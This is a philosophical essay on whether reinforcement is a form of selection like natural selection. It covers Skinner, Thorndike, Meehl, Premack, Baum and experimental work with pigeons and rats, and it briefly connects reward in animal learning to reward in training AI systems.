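# Does reward select behaviour? Skinner's selection by consequences and evolutionary analogies for training AI

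## Reinforcement, natural selection and Skinner's comparison of the two

Operant conditioning is learning in which the consequences of an animal's behaviour change how often the animal repeats it. In the standard laboratory case, a hungry pigeon stands in a box where pecking a small disc on the wall releases grain. At first the bird turns, preens, pecks at the floor and only occasionally hits the disc. Later it pecks the disc steadily. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990), whose experiments did most to establish the study of operant conditioning, came to describe it as selection. On this view, the food selected the pecking much as a cold climate selects thick fur.

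One could also report simply that pecking became more frequent. Describing the change as selection seems to add at least that the food caused it and that the bird did not need to foresee the food. Skinner made the stronger claim that the change in the bird and the change in a species are instances of one kind of causation. A person can accept the first two claims and reject the third. This difference now matters outside psychology because engineers train machines with rewards, and some people use the history of evolution to predict what such training will produce.

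In natural selection, a heritable trait spreads through a population because the individuals that carry it leave more offspring. If hawks catch pale mice on dark rock more often than dark mice, and young mice resemble their parents, the population darkens over the generations without any mouse intending it. Skinner compared the population to a single animal's repertoire, meaning everything the animal is likely to do.

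An operant is a class of behaviour defined by its effect on the environment and altered by its consequences. A rat may press a lever with either paw or with its nose, and these all count as the same operant because they all move the lever. Skinner distinguished operants, which an animal emits, from reflexes, which a stimulus elicits, as a puff of air elicits a blink. *Toward a Modern View of Pavlovian Conditioning in Applied Behavior Analysis* (2026) recounts that by "emits" Skinner meant that an observer can detect no stimulus that goes with the behaviour. A reinforcer is a consequence that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent. Grain is a reinforcer for a pigeon only if it makes pecking increase, whether or not the pigeon enjoys or needs it.

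*Spike-Based Reinforcement Learning in Continuous State and Action Space* (2009) traces the roots of reinforcement learning, a branch of computing, to early animal psychology. In this field, a reward is a number that the training procedure attaches to what a system does. A policy is the set of probabilities with which the system produces each action or output in each situation. Suppose a program that receives the question "7 × 8" answers 56 with probability 0.3 and 54 with probability 0.4. If the grader gives a reward of 1 for 56 and 0 for anything else, training adjusts the program's internal numbers so that 56 becomes more probable. The designer fixes the reward in advance, and it is still called a reward if training fails, whereas a consequence of the pigeon's behaviour counts as a reinforcer only because of its effect on that behaviour.

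### From Thorndike's boxes to one causal mode

The comparison is older than Skinner's use of it. Edward Thorndike (1874–1949), another American psychologist, had animals work their way into or out of boxes for food. *Animal Intelligence* (Thorndike, 1911) describes a monkey trying to get into a box that held a piece of banana and had its door held shut by a wire and a nail. The monkey pulled at the wire and the bars, tipped the box about, played with the nail and finally drew it out. It took 36 minutes to get in. With fresh food in the box it took 2 minutes and 20 seconds, and after more trials it dropped the useless acts altogether. Thorndike called the learning "evidently a process of selection".

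Thorndike's general principle, the law of effect, is that when an animal makes several responses to the same situation, those closely followed by satisfaction become more likely when the situation recurs, and those followed by discomfort become less likely. He defined a satisfying state of affairs by the animal's behaviour, as one that it does nothing to avoid and often acts to attain or preserve. Because timing also matters, he expected a cat to learn quickly to turn a button if this opened a door after one second, but almost certainly never to learn if the door took five hundred seconds to open.

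Thorndike also denied that an animal's need for an act helps to produce it. In his view, a difficulty only stimulates responses the animal already has, and relief strengthens the response that brought it. He provisionally proposed that this strengthening occurs because nerve cells keep close the connections that favour their own life processes. What satisfies an animal can therefore differ from what is good for it. Overeating and drunkenness, for example, strongly satisfy people but favour neither the individual nor the species.

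Thorndike's law of effect already contained most of what Skinner would later claim: responses vary, some are retained because of their results, and no foresight is involved. Skinner granted only that the law "came close". In a passage of *Cumulative Record* that the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2024) reproduces, Skinner wrote that Thorndike's experiment suggested that variations were trials and consequences were errors. The objection is presumably that a trial is an attempt at something and an error is a failure to attain it, so both words reintroduce the aim that the theory was supposed to do without.

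Skinner's own comparison appears in *Science and Human Behavior* (1953). Catania (2003), in *B. F. Skinner's Science and Human Behavior*, thinks this may be its earliest statement, and sees the book as turning from physics to biology as the model for a science of behaviour. Skinner wrote cautiously that reinforcement resembles natural selection "in certain respects", since consequences preserve or discard new forms of behaviour as they do mutations. David Palmer quotes the sentence in a 2012 foreword to Skinner's *Contingencies of Reinforcement* (1969), along with another from the 1953 book that makes a different point. Environments change from one generation to the next, so natural selection can equip an animal to salivate at the taste of food but not at the look of foods its ancestors never met. An inherited capacity for conditioning lets the animal learn to respond to those foods by sight.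 This explanation of where conditioning came from would be true even if conditioning worked nothing like natural selection, just as natural selection produced the eye although seeing is not a selection process.

Skinner became less cautious over the next three decades. In *Verbal Behavior* (1957), excerpted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2026), he wrote that the parallel between selecting an instinct and selecting a response holds "except for enormous differences in time scales". In *About Behaviorism* (1974), extracted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2017), he added a third process, the evolution of social environments, and said that all three do without prior design and prior purpose. By 1981 he was writing of a single causal mode. The psychologist John Staddon connects this growing emphasis with problems in reinforcement theory. Skinner had reported that pigeons came to repeat odd movements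 when food arrived regardless of what they did, and experiments that followed up this "superstition" study eroded the theory's early simplicity. Skinner and others responded by stressing the Darwinian metaphor, though Skinner emphasised selection while others gave variation equal weight. Such a motive does not make the comparison false, but it is a reason to ask what the comparison explains that plain reinforcement theory had not.

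### The argument of 1981

Skinner's fullest case is a four-page article in *Science*, *Selection by Consequences* (1981). It is not written as a formal argument, but one can set it out as follows:

1. Natural selection shapes species, including their inborn behaviour, through the consequences of traits for survival and reproduction.
2. Operant conditioning shapes an individual's behaviour through consequences that strengthen the responses they follow.
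3. Cultures evolve through the consequences of practices for the groups that observe them.
4. At all three levels only past consequences do any work, so there is no place for a purpose or for an agent that initiates the change.
5. Processes of this kind share a causal mode that exists only in living things, or in machines made by living things, and that replaces the causal modes of classical mechanics.
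6. Therefore a science of behaviour should replace explanations by purpose, or by a choosing self, with histories of selection.

Skinner's account begins with a molecule that could reproduce itself, and he calls reproduction the first consequence. Behaviour shaped by natural selection worked well only in conditions like those in which it had evolved. Operant conditioning removed this restriction, but it required two further products of evolution, a susceptibility to certain consequences and a supply of behaviour not already tied to particular stimuli. Natural selection and operant conditioning can both contribute to the same act. A duckling follows its mother partly because ducklings tend to move towards large moving objects, and partly because being close to such an object reinforces whatever behaviour brought the duckling there.

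Skinner thought selection was easier to observe at the second level, operant conditioning, than in biological evolution. Biologists must reconstruct the small steps by which a complex organ arose, whereas an experimenter can watch the corresponding steps in a pigeon by reinforcing first a glance at the disc, then an approach, then a peck. But Skinner also admitted that reinforced behaviour is "transmitted" only in the sense that it stays in the individual's repertoire, while traits pass from parents to offspring and practices pass down the generations of a culture. This concession is larger than his article suggests, because the biologist Richard Lewontin's well-known conditions for selection include reproduction and inheritance. At the third level, cultural evolution, a better tool reinforces the person who made it, but the culture's evolution depends on the tool's effect on the group.

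Premise 4 matters most philosophically. A species has eyes because some ancestors saw better than others and were more likely to pass the variation on, not in order that its members may see better. Likewise, Skinner wrote, "the consequences of operant behavior are not what the behavior is now for". The pigeon pecks because earlier pecks produced grain, and the grain that the next peck will produce cannot cause that peck. In a late preface to *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation (2019), he wrote that "Selection replaces purpose". The bird's persistence after someone has emptied the feeder fits this account well, but it fits equally well with the view that the bird expects grain and is mistaken.

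Skinner also rejects the idea of an initiating agent. Where people say that a species adapts to its environment, a person adjusts to a situation or a group solves a problem, he says that circumstances select the trait, the behaviour or the practice. The word "selection" is awkward here because it suggests somebody who chooses. Wasserman (2025), in *Decoupling Design from Darwinian and Skinnerian Selection*, a recent defence of Skinner, recalls that Alfred Russel Wallace raised this objection with Darwin in 1866. Wallace wrote that nature does not so much select special variations as exterminate the most unfavourable ones. Darwin conceded that the term seemed to imply conscious choice and trusted that readers would get used to it.

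Wasserman extends the argument to things that people make, where the case for foresight looks strongest. One example comes from a study of the sound holes of 470 violins. Over several centuries, the round holes of medieval fiddles became the f-shaped holes of the Cremonese makers, and the instruments' acoustic power rose. The change was gradual enough to have come from accidents of craftsmanship, with the more powerful instruments favoured. No medieval maker foresaw the f-hole, and the evidence counts against any plan for the finished form. It is much weaker evidence against purpose in each step, because a maker could have lengthened a hole slightly in the hope of a louder instrument.

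Premise 5 is the most puzzling of the six. Skinner explained that to confine selection to living things "is only to say" that selection, or the replication with error which makes it possible, defines "living". In that case this part of the premise is a stipulation and gives us no information about pigeons. Skinner also made an exception for machines, allowing that a computer can model natural selection or operant conditioning if a living thing has built and programmed it. But a computer is a mechanism, so if it can carry out selection, selection does not exclude mechanism, whoever programmed it. Skinner might reply that modelling a process is different from undergoing it, but then it is hard to see why he listed machines as an exception.

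### Whether selection excludes mechanism

José Burgos, a psychologist at the University of Guadalajara, spent about a decade on a related theory of selection by reinforcement and then gave it up. In *Selection by consequences, causality and essentialism*, Burgos (2018) objects that no defender of Skinner has made clear what the causal modes of selection and classical mechanics are, or why one should rule out the other. Burgos takes "classical" to mean Newtonian and argues that Newtonian mechanics is compatible with probability, since physicists combined the two in statistical mechanics and a machine need not be strictly deterministic. Reinforcement therefore doesn't conflict with mechanics just because it makes a response more probable without necessitating it, as the cause of a reflex does.

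Burgos adds cases in which theorists have already used concepts from Newtonian mechanics in ways that Skinner's article appears to forbid. In 1984 the philosopher Elliott Sober treated natural selection, mutation and migration as forces that change gene frequencies. The Hardy–Weinberg equilibrium, which describes the frequencies in a population where no such force acts, plays the role of Newton's inertia. In psychology, Nevin and colleagues (1983) explained an operant's resistance to change as a kind of momentum, the product of a mass and a velocity, and Killeen (1992) used Newtonian forces to explain operant conditioning within a selectionist framework. These examples are weaker than Burgos takes them to be, because the equations of mechanics may fit a process without showing what kind of cause is involved.

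Skinner's objection to mechanics seems to be less about determinism than about time. The contingencies that shaped a response lie in the past and are no longer acting when the response occurs. Skinner thought that people invent a store of information, which the organism consults, to supply a present cause. His alternative was that the contingencies have changed the organism, but a changed organism is also a present cause. Similarly, a sheet of paper folds most easily where somebody folded it last week, and explaining this doesn't require a new causal mode. So Burgos's conclusion holds on this reading of Skinner as well. There is still a good reason to want the history, because a complete description of the pigeon's nervous system might allow someone to predict the next peck but not to explain why this bird pecks discs while its neighbour turns in circles.

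The philosopher Jon Ringen had earlier defended the view that Burgos rejects. In *Adaptation, teleology, and selection by consequences* (1993), Ringen argues that reinforcement and natural selection are both selection processes, and that selection processes are neither mechanistic nor teleological (directed at an end). He classes processes that involve minds or vital forces as teleological but not mechanistic. This classification makes sense of Skinner's 1986 remark that operant behaviour is "the field of intention, purpose, and expectation". Reinforcement is meant to explain what people describe in those terms, just as natural selection explains the apparent design of the eye, without readmitting purposes as causes. Ringen presents this as a post-Darwinian extension of Francis Bacon's view that explanation by ends corrupts the sciences.

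How much Ringen and Burgos disagree depends on what "mechanistic" means. If it means that a prior stimulus triggers each response, operant behaviour is not mechanistic, because animals emit it without such a trigger. But selection is mechanistic if the word means that ordinary physical causes carry out the process. The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) clearly had this second sense in mind. He wrote that the law of effect presumes a large and varied pool of stimulus–response pairs, from which reinforcers select the appropriate ones "in an entirely mechanical way", while the rest go extinct by failing to reproduce. One can therefore take the comparison with natural selection literally and still accept mechanism. Doing so is compatible with Ringen's denial that selection aims at anything, which is the part of his position that Skinner's case against purpose needs.

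### Three readings of "the food selected the pecking"

Three people could agree to the sentence about the pigeon and mean different things by it. Dennett's version is causal: the bird did many things, grain followed one of them, and the bird repeated that one because grain had followed it. This claim could be false. If it is true, turning should have increased had the experimenter let grain follow turning instead. If pigeons peck at discs whenever food is around, whatever the pecks produce, the pecking may have increased without the grain having selected it in this sense.

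Others may use "selection" only as a name for covariance, the tendency of two quantities to vary together, with no claim about what produced it. Suppose the bird pecks the disc 10 times in its first hour and turns round 30 times, that grain follows every peck and no turn, and that the next day's counts are 60 and 5. The act that was followed by grain became more frequent, so reward and the change in frequency vary together. *Why Do Individuals Seek Information?* (2021) works with a law of effect based on covariance, but it also treats reinforcement as a process that explains why animals gain information, which a summary of frequencies could not do. Biologists have a similar dispute about natural selection. *Natural selection according to Darwin* (2022) contends that Darwin presented it as an effect of other causes, not as a cause in its own right. If that is also the right view of evolution,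 the comparison shows only that reinforcement and natural selection can be summarised in the same form, whereas Skinner's 1981 article needs them to share a causal mode.

Finally, the sentence may be true because of what its words mean. In the same late preface, as quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner names the process operant conditioning "and the selecting consequence a reinforcer". If a reinforcer is by definition a consequence that selects, nobody needs to observe a bird to know that reinforcers select. This is one source of the old charge that explanations by reinforcement are circular. Parts of the 1981 article raise the same suspicion. Skinner asks why people go on doing things in the same way for many years, and answers that either no new forms of behaviour have appeared or the prevailing contingencies have not selected them. A record of people's habits could contradict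 this answer only if someone could identify the new forms, and the consequences that would select them, without first checking which habits lasted.

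## Whether calling something a reinforcer explains behaviour

Suppose someone asks why a pigeon pecks its disc more often this week than last, and a psychologist replies that grain has reinforced the pecking. A reinforcer is by definition something that makes the behaviour it follows more frequent, so the reply means that pecking became more frequent because it was followed by something that makes it more frequent. Paul Meehl (1950), in *On the Circularity of the Law of Effect*, quotes a version of this complaint from the psychologist Leo Postman, who reworded Thorndike's law of effect as "The animal does what it does because it does it". Postman conceded that this was probably not entirely fair.

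Skinner answered the charge of circularity by saying that some stimuli produce the change in behaviour and others do not, and that we classify them accordingly. That is true, but a classification does not yet explain anything. Meehl argued more carefully that the definition is not circular, because it does not use the term it defines. Anybody can count pecks without having heard of reinforcement. He added that nobody had tried to prove the law of effect by assuming it. But Meehl thought a real difficulty remained. Something always changes after an animal acts, even if it is only the feeling of its own movement. Whenever an act becomes more frequent, a determined theorist can therefore pick out one of these changes and call it the reinforcer, and no observation could count against a law used in this way.

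### Saying in advance what will reinforce

Meehl's solution was to require that reinforcers work in more than one situation. He imagined a Martian who has never felt hunger or pleasure watching a rat in a T-shaped maze. At first the rat turns left and right about equally often, and later it nearly always turns right. A right turn twists the rat's body and takes it towards a green wall, into a box with knots in the wood, and nearer to the North Pole and a dynamo across the campus. It also leads to a cup of sunflower seeds. The Martian varies these one at a time and finds that only the seeds affect which way the rat turns. The Martian then finds that the same seeds also make a hungry rat press levers, pull chains and roll marbles.

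Meehl proposed as a general law that whatever reinforces one learnable response of a species will reinforce all of them. If so, "grain reinforced the pecking" means that grain followed the pecks, that grain is already known to increase other behaviour, and that pecking would not have increased without it. Any of these claims could be false. Meehl compared the explanation to tracing a patient's symptoms to a bacillus with known effects, which is informative even though it leaves out the details of the disease.

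The word "learnable" needs careful use. Meehl thought it would be next to impossible to train a very hungry cat, with food as the reinforcer, to carry fresh liver across a room, leave it in a box and come back. Cats can learn to carry things, so he attributed the expected failure to a stronger, interfering response, presumably eating the liver. This exception is acceptable as long as an observer can identify the interfering response. If a theorist could blame any failure on interference that nobody had seen, the explanation would become circular again.

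The psychologist David Premack thought Meehl's law was false. In *Toward Empirical Behavior Laws* (1959), he argued that whether a stimulus is a reinforcer depends on which responses it is supposed to reinforce. His rule was that if an animal has free access to two activities and does one more than the other, the chance to do the more probable one will reinforce the less probable one, but not the reverse. A rat that would rather drink than run will run in order to drink. As Eisenberger, Karpman and Trattner (1967) recount, Premack altered the conditions so that the same rats drank more than they ran at one time and ran more than they drank at another. Each activity reinforced the other when it was the more probable one, a reversal that Meehl's law does not allow.

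In *Rate Differential Reinforcement in Monkey Manipulation* (1963), Premack also tested the rule on four Cebus monkeys that had never gone short of food. The monkeys could operate a plunger, a lever, a small door and a second lever that moved horizontally. With one device available at a time, one monkey, Chicko, operated the plunger 78 times an hour, the lever 270 times, the door 382 times and the horizontal lever 543 times. Premack then locked one device and let the monkey unlock it by operating another. When the plunger unlocked the door, Chicko's use of the plunger rose to 214. When the horizontal lever unlocked the door, his use of the horizontal lever fell to 424. So the door reinforced use of the plunger but not of the horizontal lever, as Premack had predicted.

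A defender of Meehl could reply that the experiment didn't show that Chicko's use of the horizontal lever could be trained, since he already used it more than anything else. But Premack's own rule failed with another monkey, Gimbel, who operated the plunger 131 times an hour and the horizontal lever 424 times. The chance to use the horizontal lever should therefore have reinforced plunger use, which instead fell to 82 times an hour. Premack ran these sessions daily, whereas he had left four days between the earlier sessions with each device, and closer spacing lowers the rates by itself. The fall may therefore mean little, but under Premack's rule plunger use should have risen.

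There is a clearer kind of counterexample, in which the less probable activity does the reinforcing. Timberlake and Farmer-Dougan (1991), in *Reinforcement in Applied Settings*, describe schoolchildren who, left to themselves, coloured far more than they did arithmetic. When the experimenters rationed arithmetic and made it depend on colouring, the children coloured more in order to get it. What mattered was whether the arrangement would hold an activity below the level the children chose freely. This is the response-deprivation account, and it comes with a formula. Let Oi be the amount of the required activity, and Oc the amount of the activity it gives access to, when both are free. If the schedule demands an amount I of the required activity for each amount C of the other, the required activity should increase when

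I/C > Oi/Oc.

Suppose a child freely colours for 30 minutes and does arithmetic for 10, so the ratio on the right is 3. If a schedule requires six minutes of colouring for each minute of arithmetic, its ratio is 6. The usual 30 minutes of colouring would then earn only five minutes of arithmetic, half the usual amount, so colouring should rise. If the schedule requires only two minutes of colouring per minute of arithmetic, its ratio is 2. The usual colouring would then earn 15 minutes of arithmetic, more than the child wants, so colouring should not rise. The formula also accounts for Premack's successes. He usually required one unit of one activity for one unit of the other, so I/C was 1. The inequality then holds exactly when Oi is smaller than Oc, which means the more probable activity is the reward for the less probable one.

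Timberlake and Wozny (1979), in *Reversibility of reinforcement between eating and running by schedule changes*, tested Premack's rule against response deprivation. They placed rats in running wheels with food pellets for 20 minutes a day and measured how much the rats ate and ran when both were free. They then imposed schedules that would cut one activity to a third of its free level if the rat did no more of the other than before. The rats ran more when running earned food, and ate more when eating earned a chance to run. The six rats that completed both schedules averaged 726 seconds of eating when eating earned running, against 653 seconds when food was available and the wheel was not. Premack's rule cannot explain this reversal of reinforcement, because the experimenters changed only the schedule, without changing the rats' hunger or reversing their preferences.

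Response deprivation also makes wrong predictions. One quantitative version closely matched the rats' behaviour under both schedules, using a constant estimated from those schedules. It then predicted that the rats would eat for 870 seconds when eating was the only activity available, but they ate for 653. William Baum (2012) objects more generally in *Rethinking Reinforcement* that both Premack's rule and response deprivation start from how much an animal eats, drinks or runs when nothing stops it, and that neither explains why a rat will eat so much more readily than it will press a lever. That seems a fair description of what the theories leave out, but it does not make them circular, since an experimenter can measure the animal's unrestricted behaviour first and then find the prediction wrong.

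So the charge of circularity fails, although Meehl's answer to it fails too. But grain is not a reinforcer in itself, in the way that it is yellow or dry. Whether the chance to eat grain will increase pecking depends on the rest of the bird's behaviour and on how much pecking is required for how much grain. This is no objection to calling reinforcement selection, because the advantage of a trait also depends on circumstances, as thick fur is an advantage only in a cold climate.

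### Food that comes whatever the animal does

Even if we correctly predict that pecking will rise, it may not have risen because pecks produced grain. The grain might have had the same effect if it had arrived whether or not the pigeon pecked.

In Skinner's "superstition" experiment of 1948, hungry pigeons had access to food for five seconds in every fifteen, regardless of what they did. Nearly all of them developed a stereotyped habit. One turned anticlockwise about the cage, another tossed its head, and another hopped from side to side. Skinner proposed that each bird tended to repeat what it happened to be doing when the food appeared, which made the next food likely to arrive during the same movement. If he was right, food strengthens whatever comes just before it, and a contingency (an arrangement in which food depends on the act) matters only because it makes food reliably follow the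 act.

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure with much closer observation. Four pigeons received food either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds, for as many as 111 daily sessions under a single schedule, while an observer recorded sixteen kinds of behaviour. In the first few sessions, three of the birds spent most of their time with their heads in the food opening. Food followed this behaviour more often than any other, so on Skinner's account it should have become entrenched. Instead, the birds abruptly stopped doing it and began pecking the wall around the opening. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, without having pecked in any earlier session. None of the birds stopped pecking in the 45 to 140 sessions that followed.

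Just after eating, the birds did other things, such as turning in quarter circles or flapping their wings, but they usually stopped before the next food was due. Some of the superstitions Skinner reported may have been behaviours like these. If so, food hardly ever followed them closely, so it cannot have strengthened them by coincidence.

Ingvarsson and Fernandez (2022), in *Bridging the gap between laboratory and applied research on response‐independent schedules*, point out that Skinner's paper contains only one quantitative record and otherwise rests on anecdotal description. They also review nine later experiments by Timberlake and Lucas, in which nearly every pigeon turned away from the feeder after eating, came back partway through the interval, and then stepped about, bobbed its head and pressed its breast against the wall. If accidental reinforcement had produced these habits, they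 should have varied from bird to bird. People do not seem especially prone to accidental conditioning either. When Ono gave 20 students three levers and rewarded them regardless of what they did, only three developed a consistent superstition.

Even when food depends on a particular act, other behaviour can displace it. The animal trainers Keller and Marian Breland reported in 1961 that animals which seemed to have mastered a task began to drift away from it. Pigs rooted at wooden coins as if digging for food, and raccoons cleaned coins as if washing food. Staddon and Simmelhag observe that these habits delayed the food, so the law of effect cannot explain why they grew.

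The hardest case for the law of effect comes from experiments in which pigeons peck a lit disc, called a key. When the key is lit for a few seconds before each delivery of food, pigeons usually begin to peck it within a hundred pairings, although pecking earns them nothing (Brown and Jenkins, 1968). Williams and Williams (1969) then arranged for each peck to turn off the light and cancel the food that would have followed, and the pigeons kept pecking. Response deprivation explains this no better than the law of effect does, since each peck takes the bird further below the amount it would freely eat.

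The contingency does affect behaviour, although some of Staddon and Simmelhag's data seem to suggest otherwise. They required four birds to peck a key for food, and these birds pecked at about the same rate as birds that got food regardless of what they did. The requirement mainly changed where they pecked, but that is still a real effect. In several experiments that Ingvarsson and Fernandez review, pigeons had learned to peck a key for food, and their pecking fell, often almost to nothing, once food came whatever they did. The two sets of results are compatible if food makes pigeons peck and the contingency determines what they peck at. This also means that a pigeon pecking for grain, the standard illustration of operant conditioning, is one of the worst cases for finding out what consequences do.

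Baum tested the contingency more directly in a 1981 experiment, which he describes in the later article. At the start of each session, a peck during an interval produced food when the interval ended. Partway through, without warning, the rule reversed so that a peck cancelled the food, and later the first rule returned. The pigeons pecked less after the first switch and more after the second, though one bird stopped completely in the middle phase and another slowed only a little. A 2006 study by Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen likewise found conditions in which cancelling food reduced pecking to a low level. So the birds of Williams and Williams were probably sensitive to the effect of their pecks, but another cause was acting on them in the opposite direction.

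The rats in the running wheels are better evidence, because food does not obviously make a rat run, nor a chance to run make it eat. Timberlake and Wozny included two further conditions. In one, each rat got as much of the rationed activity as it had earned under the schedule, but without having to earn it. In the other, this unearned access also came at the same points in the session as before. The rats still ran or ate clearly more when doing so was required for access to the other activity. Neither the shortage nor the timing of access can explain that difference, so the contingency must have produced it.

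Shaping also provides evidence. It trains a pigeon in small steps, from glancing at the disc to pecking it. In a passage from *Upon Further Reflection* reproduced by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, Skinner remarks that a reinforcer's role is clearer in shaping behaviour than in maintaining it. He was right, at least for acts that food does not bring out anyway. A trainer can use the same grain to get one pigeon to turn in circles and another to peck, by choosing which movements the grain follows. Timberlake and Lucas trained some birds to turn and others to peck, but when food then came regardless of what the birds did, both groups tended towards the same wall-directed behaviour. These results make Dennett's causal reading of selection credible for turning but less secure for pecking.

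### Induction in place of strengthening

If food both brings out behaviour and acts through contingencies, we might not need the idea that it strengthens anything. Baum tries to do without it. He starts with events that affected survival and reproduction while a species was evolving, such as food, injury, predators and mates. He says these events induce certain activities, meaning that animals spend more time on those activities in places where the events occur. Food induces pecking in pigeons, and electric shock induces aggression in rats. The activity need not come immediately before or after the event. Because time is limited, more time on one activity leaves less for the others.

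If pressing a lever produces food, this contingency prevents the rat from eating a lot while pressing very little. It also connects the two activities. Baum holds that once pressing reliably goes with food, it becomes a food-related activity, and food induces it as it induces other such activities. Pressing then produces food, which induces more pressing, and the cycle continues. A single coincidence would not establish this connection, because food must be likely when the rat presses and unlikely when it does not, and both conditions are rarely met by chance.

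Baum's best evidence is that food can restart behaviour it has not just followed. In a 1958 experiment by Reid, rats and pigeons learned to respond for food, and students learned to respond for tokens. Reid then stopped delivering the food and tokens. On the third day, when responding had died out, he delivered a single free piece of food or a token, and a burst of responding followed immediately. No response had just occurred for the delivery to strengthen. Baum sees the same pattern in the one quantitative record from Skinner's superstition paper, which Skinner had offered as proof that accidental reinforcement could recondition a pigeon's hopping. On that record, no hop comes just before the first delivery of food, and the hopping comes after it.

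In a stranger case, a squirrel monkey had learned to press a lever to avoid electric shocks. The experimenters then changed the arrangement so that a press at the end of each interval produced the shock, and the monkey kept pressing. On the strengthening view, the shock must have changed from something the monkey worked to avoid into a reinforcer. Baum argues instead that the earlier training had made pressing a shock-related activity, so shocks induced pressing, which then produced more shocks.

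It is less clear that Baum has got rid of reinforcement. Strengthening was supposed to explain why a rat presses more after presses have produced food. Baum's answer is that pressing has become food-related and that food induces food-related activities. This leaves the question of how pressing becomes food-related. The evidence that it has is that food now induces it, which looks rather like the difficulty Meehl set out to solve. Baum can reply as Meehl did, by pointing to other effects of the connection, such as the burst after a free pellet. He also defines important events by reference to evolution, not to the behaviour being explained. But Chicko and his plunger fit this definition awkwardly, since it is hard to see why unlocking a door that leads nowhere would matter in evolutionary terms.

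Baum thinks an experiment could decide between particular theories within his general framework and the older one, but not between the frameworks themselves. He prefers his own because he finds it more plausible and more elegant. The experiments do rule out Skinner's narrower claim that food strengthens whatever it happens to follow, but not a law of effect that concerns consequences an act actually produces. Baum still speaks of selection in a reduced sense, in which contingency and induction together do the selecting. A way of dividing up time that includes a lot of pressing is "selected" because it brings more food, which is close to the version of the law of effect stated only in terms of covariance.

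### Whether responses have a strength

Baum's objection to strengthening is part of a longer dispute over what a reinforcer strengthens. Psychologists often say that reinforcement makes a response stronger, and that the response therefore occurs more often. Simon, Bernardy and Cowie (2020), in *On the "Strength" of Behavior*, object that nobody has settled what this strength is or how to measure it. Skinner at first equated it with the number of responses an animal makes after reinforcement stops. That measure proved unreliable, and he kept using the word without a clear replacement measure. Simon and colleagues ask whether a student who whispers to a neighbour throughout a lecture is showing stronger or weaker behaviour than one who shouts out a single answer in four years. The term is redundant if strength just means frequency, and the explanation is circular if strength is a hidden cause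 that we infer from frequency and then use to explain frequency.

Some researchers have tried to measure strength separately from response rate. In *Behavioral momentum and the Law of Effect* (2000), Nevin and Grace distinguished how fast an animal responds from how well its responding withstands disruption. They compared the two to velocity and mass, a comparison that Burgos cites against Skinner. They argue that response rate depends mainly on how the response is related to the reinforcer, while resistance to change depends mainly on how the surrounding stimuli are related to the reinforcer. Resistance therefore measures something that response rate does not. This also counts against treating strength as a single quantity, because a change in the animal's situation could alter one measure without changing the other.

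David Palmer defends the concept on different grounds. Much of what people do happens only once, so it has no frequency. Suppose a friend tells you in the morning to come to a restaurant at six. You do nothing about it until a quarter to six, when you look at your watch and set off. Palmer argues that the conversation raised the strength of a response that had not yet occurred, and that looking at the watch raised it enough for the response to occur. Similarly, "famous male" may not bring Darwin to mind on its own, but it may when combined with "natural selection". Palmer pictures many potential responses competing below a threshold, and he expects physiology to eventually reveal what their strength consists of.

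Simon and colleagues reply that responses which have not occurred are not behaviour, and that people who accept a cause nobody can observe tend to stop looking for causes they can observe. They propose describing activities over longer stretches of time, as Baum does. Timothy Shahan, another critic of strengthening, suggests that stimuli which accompany food act more like signposts, showing an animal where and when it can get more.

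Palmer's examples show that something in a person must change in the morning and last until evening. They do not show that it varies in amount along a single scale, or that reinforcers increase it. The explanation of the pigeon's pecking does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. Meehl wrote of response strength, but his argument requires only that one can tell when a response has become more frequent and can vary what follows it. The comparison with evolution does not require strengthening either. When hawks darken a population of mice, the proportion of dark mice rises without any individual mouse becoming stronger.

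### Whether a consequence can act on what came before it

The psychologist Emilio Ribes-Iñesta rejects the comparison with evolution altogether. In *The nonexistent link between the logic of reflex and the ideology of natural selection* (2018), he raises two objections. The first is that food delivered after a peck cannot act retroactively on that peck, so it is unclear how the food could select it. The second concerns definitions. He takes an operant to be a correlation between classes of stimuli and responses, with the reinforcer among the stimuli. The reinforcer is then part of the thing it is supposed to select, and "Reinforcers cannot select themselves." If anything, he thinks, the animal selects the consequences in operant behaviour.

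The point about definitions depends on which definition one adopts. Under Skinner's, anything a rat does that moves the lever is a press, whether or not food follows, so an experimenter can disconnect the feeder and go on counting presses. The reinforcer is therefore separate from the behaviour it selects, and we can meaningfully ask whether food changed how often the rat presses.

The problem about time has a similar answer. Meehl's working definition of a reinforcer refers to the *subsequent* strength of responses, so the claim is that grain after Monday's pecks makes pecks more frequent on Tuesday, not that it alters the pecks that produced it. Natural selection works the same way. A hawk that eats a pale mouse changes how many pale mice there will be later, but not the colour of that mouse or of any mouse born before it. In both cases selection acts on a class by changing its later members,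 so the cause still comes before its effect.

This reply does assume that Monday's pecks and Tuesday's belong to the same class, and that something carries the effect from one day to the next. Later mice are the offspring of earlier ones, so it is clear what carries the effect in their case. The pecks on both days come from the same pigeon, which the grain has changed, and Tuesday's pecks are not the offspring of Monday's in any ordinary sense.

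## Whether behaviour meets the conditions for selection

Descent matters here because the biologist Richard Lewontin made reproduction one of the conditions for selection. Lewontin argued in 1970 that a process need not involve genes, or even living things, to count as selection, as long as it has four features. Tonneau (2016), in *Reforçamento Operante e Seleção Natural*, lists them:

1. Variation: the members of a population differ in some trait.
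2. Reproduction: members produce, at least with some probability, other members of the same type.
3. Inheritance: parents pass the trait on to their offspring, again at least with some probability.
4. An effect on reproduction: some members leave more offspring than others because of their value of the trait.

The mice on dark rock meet all four conditions. Without the third, the population could not keep getting darker. If dark and pale parents had pups in the same mixture of colours, each generation would start out as pale as the last, even if hawks ate mostly pale mice every summer.

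In *A general account of selection*, Hull, Langman and Glenn (2001) tried to define selection in a way that covers genes, the immune system and operant learning without becoming empty. Their account requires repeated cycles of variation, replication and interaction with the environment. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure through copies. An interactor, such as a mouse seen by a hawk, meets the environment in a way that causes some replicators to be copied more than others. Replication and interaction have to alternate, so that each round of copying starts from the mixture left by the last round of interaction.

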